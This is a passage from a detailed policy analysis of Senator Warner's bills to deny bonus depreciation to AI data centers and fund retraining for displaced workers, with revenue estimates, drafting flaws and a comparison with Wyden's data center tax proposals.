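- A "group of structures" could be one building or a whole campus. An owner might put an AI hall among enough ordinary ones to stay below 20 percent.
- Some companies design AI chips that are not graphics processing units. Google's tensor processing units, for example, do not render images, so a site that used only those chips might fall outside the definition. A single graphics processing unit anywhere on the site would bring it back in.

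Both bills also add a rule for leased AI data centers, where one company may own the building and its cooling equipment while another owns the servers. The rule comes from a Treasury regulation written for a 1970s depreciation system. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the length of a lease does not affect how long the owner takes to deduct the property's cost, and a landlord generally classifies the property as if the tenant owned it. A landlord could not, therefore, speed up its deductions by signing a short lease. The rule would probably make little difference for servers, since computers are five-year property no matter who uses them. Whichever company owns the equipment would lose the write-off, though a landlord might recover some of the loss by raising the rent.

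The bills would apply to equipment that a business puts into service after they become law. Equipment is in service once it is ready for its assigned use. This cutoff is stricter than the one Congress used in 2025. Under the 2025 law, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Statutory Construction of Section 168(k) Amendments*, a business acquires property no later than the day it signs a binding contract for it. Warner's bills make no exception for equipment already under contract, so a company that had ordered servers expecting an immediate deduction would lose it if the servers were not ready in time. Owners would therefore have a reason to rush equipment into use before the president signed either bill.

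### How the two bills differ

| | S. 5054 | S. 5055 |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centers certified LEED Gold or Platinum | Keep the write-off | Lose the write-off |
| How long the denial lasts | No end date | Five years |
| Where the extra revenue goes | The general budget | A fund for workers |

LEED, or Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design, is a rating system from the U.S. Green Building Council. Buildings earn points for features such as efficient use of energy and water. Gold and Platinum are the top two of four levels. S. 5054 would accept certification under the latest version of LEED for either a building's design and construction or its operation. The Secretary of Energy and the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could jointly approve another standard that is at least as strict.

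The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) argues that data centers should have to meet high efficiency standards to keep a lucrative tax write-off. LEED certification would reward a more efficient building, but it does not cap the building's size. A very large data center with Gold certification could still use far more electricity and water than a small uncertified one, yet only the small one would lose the write-off.

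The disclosure rules in the rest of S. 5054 cover large data centers whether or not they run AI. Operators would report to the Department of Energy and the EPA, or to a state that chooses to collect the reports. King & Spalding notes that the bill sets fines for operators that fail to report but names no federal agency to collect the fines.

The five-year limit in S. 5055 has a drafting problem that a few extra words would fix. Under one clause, "the authority provided by section 3," the section that denies the write-off, ends after five years. The next clause ends the bill's workforce programs and explicitly ends the amendments that created them. Because the first clause doesn't mention amendments, the Treasury could argue that the change to the tax code was permanent and that only the payments to the fund had stopped. Warner clearly did not intend that, since his framework describes the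 denial as lasting "for a period of five years."

### What would happen if both passed

Each bill would add a subparagraph (C) to section 168(k)(9) of the tax code, a paragraph (11) to section 168(k) and a subsection (o) to section 168. If Congress passed both without changes, the code would have two provisions with each label.

Duplicate labels would not invalidate either bill. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, a 1988 law left section 168 with two different subparagraphs (D) in the same paragraph, and Congress relabeled one of them the next year. The notes also list several amendments whose instructions did not fit the existing text. The Code's editors made those changes anyway, based on what they thought Congress probably intended.

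The two bills also conflict over certified buildings, and new labels would not fix that. S. 5054 would let the owner of a Gold-certified data center keep the write-off, while S. 5055 would take it away. The most natural reading is that each denial applies separately, so the owner would lose the write-off for five years and regain it when S. 5055 expired. But the owner could argue that Congress would not have written an exemption that had no effect for five years.

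The conflict could also leave the fund for workers with very little money. The fund would receive only the revenue gained "by reason of" S. 5055's own amendments. If S. 5054 had already ended the write-off for every uncertified AI data center, S. 5055 would add only the revenue from certified ones. Lautz and colleagues assume in their main estimate that a tenth of the data centers otherwise covered have the certificate. On that assumption, the fund would receive about a tenth of what it would get if S. 5055 passed alone. Congress could avoid the conflict by merging the bills.

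### What the change would cost an owner

Suppose a company buys $1 billion of servers and pays the 21 percent federal corporate tax rate. With bonus depreciation, it deducts the whole $1 billion in the first year and saves $210 million in tax.

Without the write-off, a company would deduct the equipment's price on the five-year schedule: 20 percent in the first year, then 32, 19.2, 11.52, 11.52 and 5.76 percent. These percentages come from the double declining balance method in the U.S. Code. The company deducts 40 percent of the remaining cost each year, then switches to equal installments once those are larger. The deductions run into a sixth year because the law treats the equipment as if the company had bought it halfway through the first year.

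The company's first-year deduction would be $200 million, saving it $42 million in tax. The Treasury would collect $168 million more that year than under current law. In the second year, the company would deduct $320 million that it would already have deducted under current law, and the Treasury would collect $67 million less. By the end of the sixth year, the Treasury would have given back the entire $168 million.

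The company still loses money because tax savings are worth less when they come later. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, the later savings are worth about $145 million in first-year money. The remaining $23 million, or 2.3 percent of the price, is a lasting cost. That cost would be about $14 million at 4 percent and about $31 million at 10 percent, so companies would lose the most where capital is expensive.

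If getting a building certified under S. 5054 cost less than $23 million for each $1 billion of servers, the tax benefit alone would justify the work. The bill would therefore raise less money if it succeeded as an environmental measure, because each certification would reduce the revenue.

Companies without taxable profits would lose less than the example suggests, because they cannot use a huge deduction right away and have to carry the loss forward. The Joint Committee found that from 2018 to 2022 businesses did not claim bonus depreciation on about a third of the property that might have qualified, and it gave current or past losses as one likely reason. The bills would cost a profitable company such as Microsoft more than they would cost an AI startup that owned its servers and was losing money.

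### Why the revenue depends on growth

A single purchase brings the Treasury no extra revenue in the end, but companies buy servers every year. The next table shows the yearly change in Treasury revenue compared with current law. The first column covers a single purchase of $1 billion, the second covers purchases of $1 billion every year, and the third covers purchases that start at $1 billion and grow by 20.5 percent a year, the rate that Lautz and colleagues assume until 2030.

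| Year | One purchase | $1 billion every year | Purchases growing 20.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$168 million | +$168 million | +$168 million |
| 2 | −$67 million | +$101 million | +$135 million |
| 3 | −$40 million | +$60 million | +$123 million |
| 4 | −$24 million | +$36 million | +$124 million |
| 5 | −$24 million | +$12 million | +$125 million |
| 6 | −$12 million | $0 | +$138 million |

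If purchases stay steady, the Treasury's gain shrinks to zero by the sixth year, when the leftover deductions on old servers cancel out the extra tax on new ones. If purchases keep growing, the extra tax exceeds the deductions left from earlier, smaller purchases, so the Treasury continues to collect more than it would under current law. If purchases then fell, the old deductions would exceed the new tax, and revenue would drop below what current law would bring in.

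The Joint Committee's estimate for the whole economy follows the same pattern in reverse. The permanent write-off costs the Treasury about $65 billion in 2026 but only about $16 billion in 2034. Some cost remains because businesses as a group keep increasing their investment.

### The Tax Foundation's estimate

The most detailed public estimate of S. 5054 comes from the Tax Foundation. In August, Lautz and colleagues modeled the bill as removing the write-off from part of the economy's investment in information and communication equipment, which makes up about 80 percent of data center equipment. They assumed the affected amount would start at $65 billion in 2027 and grow by 20.5 percent a year through 2030, after which AI data centers' share of the investment would gradually return to its 2027 level by 2036. The Joint Committee does not appear to have published an estimate for either bill.

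They made a conventional estimate, which ignores any effect on the size of the economy, and a dynamic one, which includes it:

| Year | Conventional | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $6.9 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 2028 | $6.4 billion | $6.4 billion |
| 2029 | $6.3 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 2030 | $6.4 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 2031 | $3.7 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2032 | $1.9 billion | $0.5 billion |
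| 2033 | $0.6 billion | −$1.1 billion |
| 2034 | −$0.3 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| 2035 | −$0.8 billion | −$2.7 billion |
| 2036 | −$1.1 billion | −$3.1 billion |
| Ten-year total | $29.9 billion | $18.2 billion |

Nearly all of the conventional total arrives in the first five years. The later losses result from assuming that the boom in AI data centers fades after 2030. If the boom lasted longer, the Treasury would gain revenue for longer. The dynamic total is lower because the model predicts slightly less investment and therefore less revenue from income and payroll taxes. But the predicted damage to the economy is tiny, less than 0.05 percent of its long-run size.

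Lautz and colleagues also calculated a low and a high scenario. In the low scenario, 35 percent of data centers pass the 20 percent AI threshold and a quarter of those have the LEED certificate. The tax would then raise $17.5 billion on a conventional estimate and $11.1 billion on a dynamic one. In the high scenario, 70 percent pass and none has the certificate, and the tax would raise about $46.5 billion on a conventional estimate and $27.9 billion on a dynamic one.

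That range understates the uncertainty, because the scenarios differ in how much investment the bill would cover but assume the same total. Dividing each scenario's starting amount by the share of data centers it covers gives about $144 billion of data center equipment in 2027. The Tax Foundation cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that a few large technology companies will spend $581 billion on capital investment in 2026. Some of that will pay for land, buildings and sites abroad, which the bill would not affect. But $144 billion still looks low for 2027, when spending is expected to keep growing, so the bill could raise considerably more than $30 billion.

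Some of the model's other results suggest the opposite. By the arithmetic of the server example, denying the write-off for $65 billion of equipment would raise $10.9 billion in the first year, but the Tax Foundation expects $6.9 billion. Owners without enough profit to use the write-off would account for part of the difference. A rough check against the Joint Committee's figures suggests that the ten-year total is at least the right order of magnitude. Technology firms of all kinds claimed 13 percent of bonus depreciation in 2022, and 13 percent of the $362.7 billion cost would be about $48 billion. AI data centers are only part of that industry, but a much bigger part than in 2022.

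### Why S. 5055 would raise less over ten years

These totals do not apply to S. 5055, which has no exemption for certified buildings and so would cover more equipment while in effect. Adding back the tenth of equipment that the Tax Foundation assumes would be in certified buildings raises the group's conventional estimate for the first five years from $29.7 billion to about $33 billion.

The bill would then stop denying the write-off, but owners would still have years of deductions left on the equipment they had bought in the meantime. If companies bought $1 billion of servers every year, the Treasury would collect an extra $378 million over the first five years and give it all back over the next five. Apart from the interest saved by collecting the money early, S. 5055 would raise almost nothing from servers over a decade.

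S. 5055 would transfer each year's revenue gain to the fund for workers. After five years, when the losses would begin, the transfers would stop. The fund would keep its money, and the general budget would absorb the losses. Warner's framework describes the fund as spending the revenue from limiting a tax break, which would be true for the first five years. Over ten years, most of the money would come from the rest of the federal budget.

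Lautz and colleagues make a broader version of this objection. They call the denial mainly a "timing shift" and argue that it would discourage investment without raising much long-run revenue. They may be right about S. 5054, depending on whether AI investment keeps growing. They are close to right about the revenue from S. 5055, although a temporary fund does need its money early. Congress could decide that helping displaced workers soon is worth losing revenue in the 2030s, but it should then count that loss as part of the fund's cost.

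A temporary denial would also change when companies buy equipment. In the last months before the denial expired, an owner could save about 2 percent of the price of new servers by waiting to put them into service. Few would leave AI chips idle for a year to save that much, but many might wait a few weeks.

### Whether the tax would stop or move construction

Supporters of ending the write-off argue that it pays companies to do what they would have done anyway. Wyden (2026), a white paper from the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposes denying the write-off to new data centers, arguing that overwhelming demand makes such incentives "unnecessary and wasteful." The AI Now Institute's *Repeal or Roll Back Federal Tax Incentives and Subsidies*, from a research group critical of the technology industry, calls for ending it for all data center equipment. The Office of Senator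 Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Presses On Republicans’ Bonus Depreciation Tax Break for Giant Corporations* (2025) describes the write-off as ineffective at boosting the economy in any industry.

Recent history partly supports them. The AI building boom took off in 2023 and 2024, while the write-off fell from 80 to 60 percent and was due to disappear. Companies were therefore willing to build without a full deduction, although rapidly rising demand for AI may have hidden some effect of the smaller write-off. A 2.3 percent increase in the cost of servers is also unlikely to stop a project whose main difficulty is getting enough chips and electricity.

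The tax would matter more once the boom slowed, because companies would then be choosing among projects that barely paid for themselves, and 2.3 percent could decide whether some went ahead. This is a reason to give the Tax Foundation's lower dynamic estimate more weight for the 2030s than for the next few years. It also favors a denial that expires, as the one in S. 5055 would.

Lautz and colleagues also warn that companies could move data centers abroad, because the bills would not affect investment outside the United States. But a company that moved would still lose the write-off. The Joint Committee explains that American law already denies bonus depreciation to equipment used mainly in other countries and requires companies to deduct its cost in equal yearly amounts. That is slower than the schedule Warner would leave in place at home. A foreign government could still attract companies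 with low taxes or generous deductions, since subsidiaries pay much of their tax under local rules. The bills would make such offers slightly more attractive, but differences in the price of power or the wait for a grid connection could easily matter more.

### Whether existing taxes are enough

Lautz and colleagues doubt that AI needs special tax treatment. If AI companies make unusually large profits, they will owe more corporate income tax, as well as property tax on their buildings, and their shareholders will owe more capital gains tax. If the benefits spread through the economy instead, other companies' profits and workers' wages will rise, and the government will collect more tax on both.

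Unusually large profits are still taxed under bonus depreciation. When a company deducts the full cost of a $100 server at once, the government gives up $21 in tax and then takes 21 percent of whatever the server earns, as if it had bought a 21 percent stake. If the server earns just enough to justify the investment, the government gets no more than a fair return on its $21, so the company effectively pays no tax on that return. If the server earns more than that, the government also gets 21 percent of the extra profit. Spreading out the deduction would mainly raise the tax on ordinary returns, so Warner's bills are a poor way to tax AI windfalls.

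The same reasoning weakens the claim that the current rules are neutral. Companies that borrow to buy servers can usually deduct the interest, within limits, as well as the cost of the servers. Together, these deductions can give a project that only just breaks even a negative tax rate, which is a subsidy. But this is true of borrowed money in every industry that uses bonus depreciation, so it is a reason to change the general rule. It is not a reason to take the write-off away from data centers while keeping it for a factory full of robots, which might displace more workers.

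Warner argues in his framework that if federal policy supports the infrastructure behind AI, it should also support the workers who have to adjust to it. Existing taxes would not do that automatically, because their revenue goes into the general budget and Congress decides each year how to spend it. Congress could pay for the same help from that budget without changing the write-off, so linking the fund to data centers would mainly make it easier to defend politically.

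## How Warner's fund would help displaced workers

The fund in S. 5055 would pay for training, college tuition and better data on the job market. It would also give money to employers that retrain staff whose jobs AI is changing. It would not generally give people an income while they retrained. If it received about $6 billion a year, it would have nearly twice as much as the main federal job training grants get now. But Congress would have to vote separately to spend any of the money. The Secretary of Labor could divide it almost however they chose, and the programs would probably end before anyone could spend the last year's revenue.

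### How the money would reach the fund

The extra tax from AI data centers would first go into the general fund, the Treasury's main account. Under the text Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate, the Treasury would calculate once a year how much more it had collected over the previous 12 months because of the bill, then transfer that amount to the fund for workers.

The amount would have to be an estimate, because the Treasury can see what companies deducted but not what they would have bought and deducted under the old law. Many companies also would not yet have filed their returns for the year. S. 5055 does not specify a method for making the estimate or a procedure for correcting a transfer that later proves too large or too small. An administration that disliked the fund could keep the transfers low by choosing cautious assumptions.

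S. 5055 would reserve the fund's money for workers, but the money would be available only "to the extent provided for by appropriation Acts," so none of it would reach them unless Congress approved the spending in its budget bills. Until then, the Treasury would invest the balance in federal bonds and credit the interest to the fund. The government would in effect be lending the money to itself and using the cash for something else.

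Budget bills often pass late. Congress did not enact the 2026 job training funding until February 3, four months into the fiscal year, according to *Program Year (PY) 2026 Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) Title I* (2026), a notice from the Employment and Training Administration, the Labor Department agency that distributes the money. S. 5055 would add the fund's programs to WIOA, the main federal law on job training.

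Congress could also use the fund to replace money it already spends. S. 5055 would require the fund to add to other spending on workers, but a later Congress could still cut the ordinary grants. A House spending bill for 2027 would give states $1.81 billion to train adults and displaced workers, down from about $1.97 billion for 2026. If the fund had already existed, Congress could have used it to make up the difference, leaving total spending on training unchanged.

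The five-year limit could also leave the programs with money they have no authority to spend. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, and the Treasury made the first annual transfer a year later, the fifth and last would fall on July 1, 2032, the day the programs' legal authority ends. Under the assumptions Lautz and colleagues used for S. 5054, that transfer would be worth about $4 billion, and S. 5055 has no instructions for leftover money. Letting the programs run a year or two longer than the tax would fix this.

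### Who would control the spending

S. 5055 would create a National Workforce Transition Board inside the Department of Labor. The secretary of labor would head the board, and the secretaries of education and commerce would also sit on it. The labor secretary would appoint the remaining members after consulting the other two. A third of the appointees would represent business, a third unions and other worker groups, and a third would come from government, workforce agencies and colleges.

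The bill does not set the board's size. If the board had 12 appointed members, business and labor would have four each, and government and education together would have seven, counting the three secretaries.

The framework from Warner's office describes the board as administering the fund, but the bill's text makes the board advisory. The board would publish an annual strategy identifying the occupations, industries and places AI is most likely to change, and recommend how much to spend on each activity. The Secretary of Labor would make the decisions and could ignore the board's advice.

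The secretary would have very wide discretion over how to spend the money. The bill sets only one amount, $3 million for a study of labor market data, which is 0.05 percent of the total in a year when the fund has $6 billion. The secretary could put most of the rest into tuition or grants to employers, and the business and labor members could object only in their annual report. Congress could limit this discretion by attaching instructions when it released the money.

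### Who would get priority

Workers would get priority if they were losing work or at risk of losing it, needed help to move into stable employment, and belonged to at least one of these groups:

- People receiving unemployment benefits
- "Dislocated workers," the term in WIOA that covers most people who have lost a job in a layoff or closure
- People whose hours, earnings or job opportunities have fallen substantially
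- Recent high school or college graduates, and entry-level workers in fields where hiring is declining
- Workers in occupations, industries or regions that the Secretary of Labor identifies as exposed to AI or other changes
- People trying to move into fields that need more workers

The text of the fifth group also covers workers exposed to "animation," which is presumably a slip for "automation."

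Workers would not have to show that AI was the "sole or primary cause" of their difficulties. Judging the cause of each job loss would delay help and invite appeals. The secretary would instead use evidence such as unemployment claims, wage records and trends in entry-level hiring to decide who gets priority.

Under this wording, a secretary could still demand evidence that AI was one cause among several, though that would go against the bill's purpose clause, which calls for eligibility rules based on labor market data.

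The larger drawback of this approach is that the fund would also help many people whose problems have nothing to do with AI. They may need training just as much, but helping more of them would leave less money for each person and weaken the case for taxing data centers in particular.

### What the fund could do for a paralegal

Suppose a 24-year-old paralegal is in her second year at a law firm that has bought software that summarizes documents and has stopped hiring junior staff. She still has a job, but she has less work and little chance of promotion. Warner expects many people to be in her position. Belmore reported that he predicted significant losses of white-collar jobs within two to five years and feared that careers in "traditional finance or traditional corporate" work would disappear.

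She would probably get priority as an entry-level worker in a field where hiring is declining. But she would also have to show that she needed help moving into stable employment, and a strict secretary might decide that her job was already stable. If the firm let her go, she would qualify more easily. A classmate who finished the same college course but never found a paralegal job could qualify as a recent graduate, even though layoff counts would miss him and he probably could not get unemployment benefits, since he had lost no job.

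One option for her would be an individual training account, which WIOA already offers. A local workforce office approves a course and pays the training provider directly. S. 5055 would give these offices more money and waive two of the usual conditions. She would not have to show that other grants, such as federal Pell Grants for students, were unavailable or too small. People with low incomes also would not get priority over her.

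The office would still have to agree that she needed training to find or keep a job that could support her. It might not agree while the firm was paying her a decent salary.

Waiving the low-income priority would open the fund's training accounts to more middle-income office workers, the people Warner is most worried about. About 60 percent of participants in WIOA's adult program have low incomes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Service Data for the Adult Activities Program*. Poorer applicants would keep their priority for the ordinary grants.

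If she wanted a nursing degree, a tuition grant might suit her better. The money would go from the Labor Department to her state, then to the state's higher education agency, and then to a college, which would choose the students. She would pay a third of the cost when she enrolled and another third if she dropped out, which for a $9,000 course would be $3,000 each time.

The second payment would encourage students to finish and would save the government money when they didn't, but it could deter the people who most need help. A student who ran out of savings, fell ill or accepted a good job halfway through would owe the same $3,000, because the bill has no exceptions. The bill also has no provision for students who are partway through a course when the programs end.

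Tuition grants are exempt from the priority rules, and the bill counts students as workers, so a college could give all its places to 18-year-olds who have never had a job. These grants most resemble the nursing courses Warner talked about in March. They might be a good way to train more nurses, but the money might not go to displaced workers.

The paralegal could also join a program run by a sectoral partnership, a group of organizations that trains people for one industry. For example, a hospital, a union and a community college might teach her to manage medical records. Each partnership would need at least three members from a list of eight kinds of organization.

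Local workforce boards would favor partnerships that met any one of several conditions, such as having employers that commit to interviewing or hiring people who finish the training. Because partnerships could include other kinds of members and meet a different condition, a college and two public agencies could get money without any employer involved. That would weaken the main advantage of training people for a particular industry.

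While a displaced worker trained, the Labor Department could help with child care, transportation, housing or health benefits, but it would not replace her salary. A worker with rent to pay might have to study in the evenings or choose the shortest course instead of the best one. Wyden's rival proposal includes income support, whereas S. 5055 mentions unemployment benefits only as something pilot programs might try.

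### Grants to employers

The paralegal's firm could also apply for a grant to keep her. The firm would have to give the state or local workforce board a plan explaining how AI was changing its jobs and how it would put other options ahead of layoffs. It could spend the grant on paid training, for example, or on supplementing her wages while she moved to a new role.

The firm would also have to sign an agreement, or "compact", with the Secretary of Labor. The compact would set targets for keeping staff, moving them to other jobs or "responsibly transitioning" them. It would also set standards for the pay and benefits of people who changed roles, require the firm to consult them, and set out how the government would recover the money if the firm broke the terms.

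Workers could get help from the fund without connecting their jobs to AI, but an employer would have to show a connection to AI to get a grant. Some employers would probably describe an ordinary reorganization as a response to AI, and others would collect money for training they would have paid for anyway. Recovering misused funds would discourage fraud but would not solve the second problem, because an employer that trained its staff as agreed would have broken no rule.

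The compacts' effect would depend on their targets, and the bill sets no minimum. It also does not define responsible transitioning, so a layoff with plenty of notice and some help finding work might count. Large employers would have an advantage because they have lawyers and personnel departments to negotiate with the government, while a small law firm might not think the grant was worth the effort. Because the grants are for people already on the payroll, they would not help graduates an employer had decided not to hire.

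### Pilots and better data

The Labor Department could also pay for a limited number of pilot projects. These could include wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a lower-paid job. If the paralegal moved from a $55,000 job to a $45,000 one, a program that covered half of the loss would pay her $5,000 a year. The bill doesn't specify the rate or length of the payments. Other pilots could test apprenticeships or portable benefits, which workers keep when they change employers.

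The spending on data gets little attention in the debate, but it could be useful. States could get grants to add job titles, hours and work locations to the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance. Those records usually show each person's earnings but not their job. With job titles, a state could see whether its law firms had halved their junior staff while keeping as many senior paralegals. It would still need other information to learn which firms had bought AI software.

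The secretary would have to report the study's first results within 90 days and set aside money for better data at about 180 days. But if the first transfer into the fund came after a year, the fund would be empty on both dates unless Congress had put in money separately.

In the same part of the bill, these deadlines run from the enactment of "this Act." Because the clause would become part of WIOA, which Congress passed in 2014, the reports would already be 12 years late under a literal reading. The later deadlines don't have this problem because they refer to the new bill by name.

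S. 5055 also requires the government to check whether the programs work. The Labor Department would set measures of employment, earnings, job quality and other results, and the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would review the programs within three years. But the bill does not require anyone to compare participants with similar people who got no help, so a program could look successful only because the economy was improving.

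The required measures also do not include cost. WIOA's existing rules require states to report the average cost per participant, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *PY 2024 Annual Narrative*. A separate Labor Department review of whether to extend the fund would be due between four and five years after the bill became law. If the review arrived at the five-year mark, Congress would get the recommendation on the day the programs expired.

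### Where the training money would go

Each local area would get the same share of the money for training accounts as it gets of existing WIOA grants. This would let the Labor Department pay out the money quickly, without designing a new formula. But the existing formulas are based on unemployment and economic disadvantage, not exposure to AI.

A state's grant for dislocated workers depends on how many unemployed people it has, how far its unemployment exceeds a set level and how many of its people are long-term unemployed. Its grant for adults depends on unemployment in the worst-affected areas and on the number of disadvantaged adults. For 2026, the Employment and Training Administration used unemployment figures for periods ending in June and September 2025, and survey data on disadvantage from 2016 to 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

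The formulas also limit how much a state's share of a grant can change each year. It cannot fall below 90 percent of the previous year's share or rise above 130 percent. In the 2026 grants for young people, which have the same limits, Colorado and Kansas reached the upper limit, while Illinois and Connecticut reached the lower. A state whose share ought to double at once would need three years of maximum increases, and the fund might have only four years to spend its money.

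The paralegal's shorter hours would not bring her area any more money, because she still has a job. A prosperous city with many law firms and banks could have thousands of workers like her and still get a small share. The formulas would give the city more money if AI sharply raised unemployment there, but only after a delay.

The other grants have no such formula, so each secretary could decide whether to send more of that money to places where AI had displaced many workers.

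The fund would reserve no share for communities that host data centers, although Warner's framework describes it as an investment in communities as well as workers. The secretary could give priority to regions exposed to technological change, but a county with many data centers may not be one of them. It might be gaining work for electricians and plumbers, whom Warner expects to benefit from the building boom.

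Leaving out host communities makes the fund more useful to displaced workers, who would not have to share it, but it gives people who live near data centers less reason to accept them.

### How many people $6 billion would help

Congress provided $3.2 billion for WIOA's programs in 2026, including $948 million for youth, $876 million for adults and $1.4 billion for dislocated workers. If the fund added $6 billion a year, slightly less than Lautz and colleagues expect S. 5054 to raise in each of its first four years, it would nearly triple that total. Local offices and colleges would have to expand quickly to spend the money and then shrink again when the programs ended.

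According to the Congressional Research Service, the adult program spends an average of about $2,400 on each person in training and about $1,600 on each person receiving career services, such as help with a job search. At $2,400 each, $6 billion would train 2.5 million people a year.

That number is much too high. It leaves no money for child care, employers or data, and an average of $2,400 suggests that many of the courses are short or that other grants pay part of the cost. If half of the fund went to training and each person needed $10,000, the number would fall to 300,000.

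Whether the fund would be large enough depends mostly on how many people would share it. The table divides $6 billion equally among three groups, using the earlier figures from Challenger, the YouGov survey and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The number of unemployed people is approximate and based on the November unemployment rate.

| People sharing $6 billion | Number | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|
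| Job cuts that employers attributed to AI, January to November 2026 | 142,000 | $42,000 |
| Workers who said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 | 5 million | $1,200 |
| Everyone unemployed in November 2026 | 6.8 million | $880 |

If the fund helped only the first group, it could pay for a long course and much of the living costs for each person. If it helped everyone in the last group, it would cover less than half of an average WIOA course per person. The actual amount per person would fall somewhere in between, because most unemployed people find work without retraining and would never apply. The priority rules would not bring that amount much closer to the first group's, because a person receiving unemployment benefits has the same priority whether or not AI contributed to the layoff.

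The fund's income would also depend on how many servers companies bought, not on how many people lost their jobs. If AI investment collapsed and caused a recession, the transfers would shrink just as more people needed help. If companies instead bought servers rapidly because AI could do more and more work, the fund would grow at about the time more workers needed it.

### The arguments over the fund

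Warner's framework justifies the fund partly on the grounds that the existing training system is short of money, flexibility and data. The fund would clearly bring in more money and pay for better data. It would add flexibility by dropping the test of whether AI caused a job loss, but sending training money through the old formulas would take away some of that flexibility.

The bill's two endorsers, Goodman and Jyotishi, gave their reasons in statements released by Senator Mark Warner's office. Goodman praised the fund for preparing workers for possible disruption. Jyotishi wrote that technology has raised living standards for centuries, but that this "doesn't absolve policymakers" from easing its effects on workers and families. Jyotishi also liked the fund's time limit, its support for sectoral partnerships and the way it would bring government, industry and unions together.

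Jyotishi also wrote that the fund would work "without asking anything of everyday Americans." This is roughly true while the tax is in force, although companies might pass on some of the cost. Once the tax ended, the general budget would have to absorb the lost revenue, so the claim would no longer be true.

Lautz and colleagues, the bills' most detailed critics, object to the tax but do not assess the training programs. They cite a large body of research that finds the benefits of new technologies spread widely instead of going mainly to the innovators. If AI follows that pattern, that is a reason not to single out AI companies for higher taxes. The case for the fund would remain, because a technology can benefit most people and still leave some workers, such as paralegals, without careers.

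### Warner's tax credit for training

Warner had already proposed a way to pay for training without a fund. On December 16, 2025, he and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois, introduced the Investing in American Workers Act. It would give employers a tax credit worth 20 percent of any increase in their spending on training workers who earn $96,000 or less, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Krishnamoorthi Introduce Legislation to Help Workers Adapt to AI-Driven Economy* (2025). If the law firm raised its spending on eligible training from $100,000 to $150,000, it would save $10,000 in tax.

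Warner modeled the bill on the existing tax credit for research and development. He argued that the tax code rewards companies much more for investing in machines and software than for investing in people. The bill's credit would cover apprenticeships, community college courses and other training that leads to a recognized credential. Small employers and tax-exempt organizations could use it to reduce their payroll taxes, so a small business with no taxable profit could still benefit.

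The credit has some advantages over the employer grants in S. 5055. A company could claim it without negotiating a compact, and Congress would not have to approve the money every year. Because it rewards only additional spending, it would also waste less on training that companies already provide. The National Skills Coalition, Jobs for the Future, the American Association of Community Colleges and the personnel software company Workday support the bill.

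A 20 percent credit leaves the employer paying 80 percent of the extra cost, so it would mainly encourage companies that already had some reason to train people. A firm that expects software to replace its paralegals has little reason to spend $8,000 of its own money to get $2,000 from the government, especially if the new skills would help them find work elsewhere. The credit would not directly help people without an employer. In July, Sen. Mark Warner's office listed the credit alongside the fund as part of an effort to prepare workers for AI. The credit could help people before they lost their jobs and the fund could help them afterward, but the credit would reduce federal revenue, and the data center tax would not pay for it.

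## Wyden's excise tax and other federal proposals

Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would end bonus depreciation for new data centers, much as Warner would. He would also charge data center operators a yearly tax on their sales, which would keep raising money after the revenue from Warner's bills had faded. Wyden would help displaced workers support themselves while they retrained, which Warner's fund generally would not. Other Democrats have proposed taxing data centers' electricity or AI companies' sales. Economists disagree about whether a special tax on AI makes sense, and the answer depends largely on whether the tax code already favors machines over workers.

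### From a white paper to draft bills

In June, an aide said in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that Wyden wanted to tax technology companies and use the money for a wage-security program for people who lose their jobs to AI. On August 6, Wyden released a white paper on the tax, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*. On October 23, he released draft text for two bills, a data center tax package and the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act.

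Between August and October, Wyden settled on a use for the money. The white paper had included a request for public suggestions and gave only his view that people harmed by AI should be a priority. The heading of the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes the excise tax as a way "to Fund Worker Assistance." Wyden also added research and development credits to the tax breaks he would end.

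That heading states a purpose but does not legally guarantee it. The announcement mentions no trust fund, and the tax and the benefits are in separate drafts, so Congress could pass either one alone. S. 5055, by contrast, names a fund and specifies what the Treasury must pay into it.

Workers might still be better off under Wyden's arrangement. States must pay unemployment benefits to everyone who qualifies, without waiting for Congress to approve the spending each year. If Wyden's new benefits worked the same way, they would continue even when data center revenue fell short. Money in Warner's fund, by contrast, could go unspent if Congress didn't approve its use.

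### What Wyden would tax

The white paper would take three existing tax breaks away from new data centers:

- Bonus depreciation on the equipment that companies buy to build and supply them.
- Opportunity zone benefits, which reduce taxes for people who invest in designated low-income areas. The committee staff argue that data centers create few lasting jobs there.
- Favorable treatment of rent paid to real estate investment trusts, companies that own property and largely avoid corporate tax by passing their income on to shareholders.

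Warner's bills would deny the write-off for new servers in an old AI data center, whereas the white paper proposes denying it only for new construction. Wyden's proposal has no AI test, so no one would have to measure whether 20 percent of a building runs AI, but it would also cover a data center that only stores photos.

The larger change is the excise tax, which the white paper describes as a gross receipts tax at a "low single-digit rate" on the operators of data centers in the United States. The operator is whoever runs the site and can sell its services, usually the owner. The October announcement keeps an excise tax on operators but gives no rate or thresholds. The details that follow are from August, when the staff offered several of them only as examples, so the October draft may differ.

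Three kinds of site would be exempt. The first is "internet infrastructure," which the staff did not define. The second is small corporate computer departments that serve a company's own employees, unless the company sells AI or cloud computing. The third is small local operators, unless they sell to a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run the largest data centers.

All but the largest companies would also get a discount for equipment and buildings they had put into service before 2024, when the building boom was just starting. If a data center had $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax would fall by 20 percent. The discount would shrink as operators replaced old servers, and most of it would probably disappear within a few years.

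### Taxing a company that sells to itself

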